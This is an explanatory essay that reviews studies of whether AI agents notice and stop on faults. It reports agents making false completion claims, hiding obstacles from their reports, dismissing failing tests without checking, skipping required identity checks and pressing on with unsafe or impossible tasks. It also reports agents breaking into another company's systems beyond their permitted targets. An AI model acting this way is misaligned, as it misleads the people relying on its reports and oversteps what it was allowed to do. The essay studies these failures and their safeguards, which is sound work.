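With instructions from a recording, Opus completed 14 tasks instead of 22, and the next three agents in the table also completed fewer. These four agents did no more damage overall, because valid failures replaced the lost successes. GPT-5.4 had a perfect safety record because it completed only one of 28 tasks.

The rates of damage did not change, but some agents' reports of success became somewhat less reliable when their instructions came from a recording. With the expert's instructions, Kimi reported success 20 times and was wrong 8 times. With instructions from a recording, it reported success 16 times and was wrong 9 times. Sonnet and Haiku also became somewhat less reliable, while Opus barely changed. These counts are too small to support firm conclusions about any one agent, since each agent did each task only once with each type of instructions.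 The agents also shared the same 28 sets of generated instructions, so one badly written set could have made them all fail the same task.

The experiment doesn't show whether missing checks caused the lower success. The recordings showed the screen and highlighted mouse clicks but didn't log keystrokes, so the generated instructions may have lacked keyboard shortcuts as well as the expert's unstated assumptions, and either could have lowered success. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since the study appeared in August 2026, and those may perform better with incomplete instructions.

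The recordings supplied only the steps. Reintjes and colleagues provided each task's goal and wrote the programs that judged the result, so nobody had to work out from a recording what a correct result looks like. Every task also had a goal for the agent to reach, so a valid failure was never the best outcome. A failure in these tests would correspond to a clerk leaving a good invoice unpaid. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether an agent would hold a bad invoice.

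Neither *LegacyWorld* nor the broader studies of whether agents check their work tested whether a check recovered from a person's demonstration helps an agent catch a planted fault. Tencent's visa example, in which an agent copied a cross-check from a recording, comes close, but it is a single case and the cross-check was visible in the recording.

### Three ways to miss a fault

An agent that pays one of the clerk's mismatched invoices may never have opened the supplier file, may have had both account numbers without noticing that they differed, or may have noticed and paid anyway. A few studies examined agents' actions closely enough to find examples of each failure.

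### Not looking

In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had the coding agents Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5.5) and Codex (running GPT-6 Astra) control robot arms. The 30 tasks included inserting a graphics card and using a balance to find a fake coin. The agents weren't told whether they had succeeded, so they had to decide when to declare a task complete. They could also give up.

The agents seldom gave up. Among the simulated attempts that failed, 82.1% of Claude Code's and 70.9% of Codex's ended with a claim that the task was complete. Of all their completion claims, 26.0% of Claude Code's and 21.8% of Codex's were false. In a closer analysis of 23 tasks, Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without looking at the scene again, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way. On a real robot, a program written by Claude Code placed three dominoes and reported that the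 task was complete without checking the spacing between them.

Coding agents have a related weakness in that they often miss errors in their own earlier work. In *FEATUREARC*, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues at Tencent, an agent builds a software feature in stages, each adding to its earlier code. Hidden tests check every stage, but the agent never sees the results. Across ten agents and 73 features, agents failed to notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one. The strongest agents did no better, with rates of 95.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 95.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

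The agents' own tests rarely rechecked earlier stages, and the effects of missed errors accumulated. Agents passed the hidden tests for new behaviour in 70.2% of stages that followed a success and 22.6% of those that followed a failure. Of the 525 runs with at least one failed stage, only 14 ended with a feature that worked as a whole. These agents had more trouble finding errors than repairing them. They repaired the earlier error in 34 of the 50 stages where they noticed one.

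*Willful Disobedience* counts violations that outcome scores miss in customer-service tests of three older models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks in 58 runs but broke at least one procedural rule in 48 of them. This figure overstates the problem, because many of the violations had nothing to do with checking. In 449 of the 723 violations across all its runs, the model wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message.

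The researchers' software, AgentPex, also counted 30 skipped verifications by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though this total includes runs that failed. In the airline case, confirming the cancellations would have been a sensible precaution, but the airline's rules may not have required it. The violations by o4-mini are closer to the clerk's case, because it skipped a required check of the customer's identity seven times before changing an account.

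### Looking without recognising the problem

The robot agents often had the evidence they needed to detect their failures. Bai and colleagues showed the last camera images the agent had received to a language model in a fresh conversation and asked it to judge whether the task had succeeded. It detected the failure in 70.2% of the cases where Claude Code had falsely claimed success, and in 80.9% of those for Codex. Codex's judge was the same underlying model as the agent, so that model could evidently detect most of these failures when judging was its only task.

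A separate reviewer is therefore an attractive remedy for the clerk's firm. The reviewer would receive the invoice and the supplier file, but not the history of the nearly finished task. The firm would also need to measure how often the reviewer stops a task that should continue.

Bai and colleagues instead tried adding automatic checks after each grasp and placement. They compared three versions over 60 attempts each. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

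| Version | Failed attempts | Failed attempts that the agent declared complete |
|---|---|---|
| No added checks | 16 | 14 (87.5%) |
| Reports failed actions | 16 | 13 (81.2%) |
| Reports failed actions and retries them | 20 | 15 (75.0%) |

The percentage of failures that ended in a false claim fell, but the number of false claims hardly changed. In the last version, the percentage was lower only because the agents failed more often. The checks agreed with people's labels 88.6% of the time, but they tested individual actions. A robot can grasp and place every object without completing the task, and confirming each step of a payment wouldn't show that the money went to the right company. Retrying didn't help much, since only 2 of 32 corrections recovered a failed grasp.

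Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026; not the *FEATUREARC* group), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of longer tasks for evidence that the agents had missed. The runs came from six systems in which several agents work together, mostly on research questions. A language model read each run in full, located the error that led to the failure, and looked for anything before the end of the run that contradicted it.

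It found contradicting evidence in 68 runs (72%). In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on unchanged, bringing the total to 60 of the 68 runs (88%). Agents acted on the evidence in only 7.

In a case from another collection, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited. Two of the observations it received contained evidence of the mistake, but it kept reporting for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

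The 88% doesn't measure how often agents overlook evidence in general, because the sample contains only failures. Suppose agents make an error in 1,000 runs, notice it in 900 and fix it. A researcher who studied only the other 100 would find that agents had ignored nearly all the evidence. The annotating model also knew that the runs had failed, which makes contradictions easier to spot than they were during the run. Wang and colleagues have no figures yet on how well the model's labels agree with people's, though in 59% of the runs with a human label it placed the error within one step of where a person had.

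Agents sometimes check for the wrong thing. On the *FEATUREARC* tasks, agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own test passing, but only 52.7% of those stages also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. Across all stages the figure was 50.4%, so the agents' tests were almost uninformative. More thorough tests helped somewhat, but 45% of stages still failed when the agent's tests covered every requirement.

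An agent can write a test for the right requirement and still specify the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues at Tencent examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered everything and passed but the hidden tests failed, with no earlier error to blame. In 34 of them, the agent got wrong a behaviour that its instructions stated explicitly. An invoice agent could make a similar mistake by checking the account number against last month's invoice, because the numbers would match if the same fraudster had sent both.

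### Recognising the problem without stopping

In 19 long runs, the agent acknowledged evidence of a problem but continued anyway. One agent asked to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of the responses completely removed the error, and only 4 removed part of it. The agents typically changed what they did next but kept the false belief that had caused the problem, so the problem came back in a different form. For example, an invoice agent might respond to a mismatch by reloading the page and trying the payment again.

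Coding agents also tend to dismiss failing tests without checking whether they caused the failure. On the *FEATUREARC* tasks, 367 stages ended with the agent's own test failing. In 321 of these, the agent said that the failure was unrelated or had existed before it started, but it had confirmed this by running the same test on the original code in only 23 cases. Some of these explanations may have been correct, since 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test passed the hidden tests.

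Tests with impossible or unsafe tasks measure this failure more directly, because continuing is the wrong response. *Just Do It!?* (2025) introduced BLIND-ACT, 90 computer tasks that test whether an agent pursues its goal regardless of whether the goal is feasible or safe. All nine models in the study did so at high rates. Prompting them to consider the context or to reflect helped only to a limited extent. The researchers describe a "thought–action disconnect", in which an agent's reasoning doesn't carry over to its actions. They also found that smaller models seemed safer only because they were less capable, the same effect seen with GPT-5.4 in *LegacyWorld*.

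GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, did better on a narrower test. OpenAI's announcement of the model described an evaluation that drew on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into that company's systems during a security test. The evaluation tests whether a model given a hard or impossible task goes beyond the targets it has permission to use. Without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in its products, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Respecting limits is part of stopping well, but an agent that kept trying permitted methods for hours would also score 0%, so the result doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra recognises when to give up.

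The way testers create impossible tasks affects which checks they can test. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* runs several agent systems on a solvable task, then removes the tools that every successful run used. This works well for tools needed to finish the job, such as the payment form for the clerk's good invoices. But it could miss the supplier file, because an agent that never opened the file would also count as successful. To test what an agent does when it can't compare the account numbers, a tester would have to choose that file for removal by hand.

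### Taking the stop out of the model's hands

A developer can also build the stop into the software, so that it doesn't depend on what the model decides. In *BT-Agent*, Hübel and colleagues gave their robot fixed guards that repeatedly test conditions such as the battery level while the robot acts, and that the language model can't switch off. When the researchers simulated a battery at 9%, a guard kept the robot from setting off, and the model reported the problem and abandoned the task. In tests that interrupted a moving robot, the command to stop took effect in a median of 19 milliseconds, while the model needed more than three seconds to choose its next action.

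Even with the guards, other problems still affected the robot's agent. Hübel and colleagues ran 161 tasks in a text simulation with and without planted faults, using models of four sizes. The faults lowered their agent's success rate by 2.3 to 9.4 percentage points, leaving it at 59.2% with the largest model. At every model size, their design still did better under faults than the three they compared it with. In one example, their agent and another received identical observations until a blocked route stopped both. Theirs moved to another viewpoint and finished the task, while the other kept retrying the route and later ran out of attempts. The success rates under faults combine faults that produce an error message with faults that falsely report success, so they can't be used to tell how often the agents checked more than the message.

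It also matters what a model tells people after it has been stopped. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

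An agent that leaves an obstacle out of its report may still have recognised it, so this is a failure to report rather than to check. The omission can still undo the benefit of stopping. If the agent can't open the supplier file and leaves an invoice unpaid without saying why, the accounts manager may assume it was an oversight and pay the invoice by hand.
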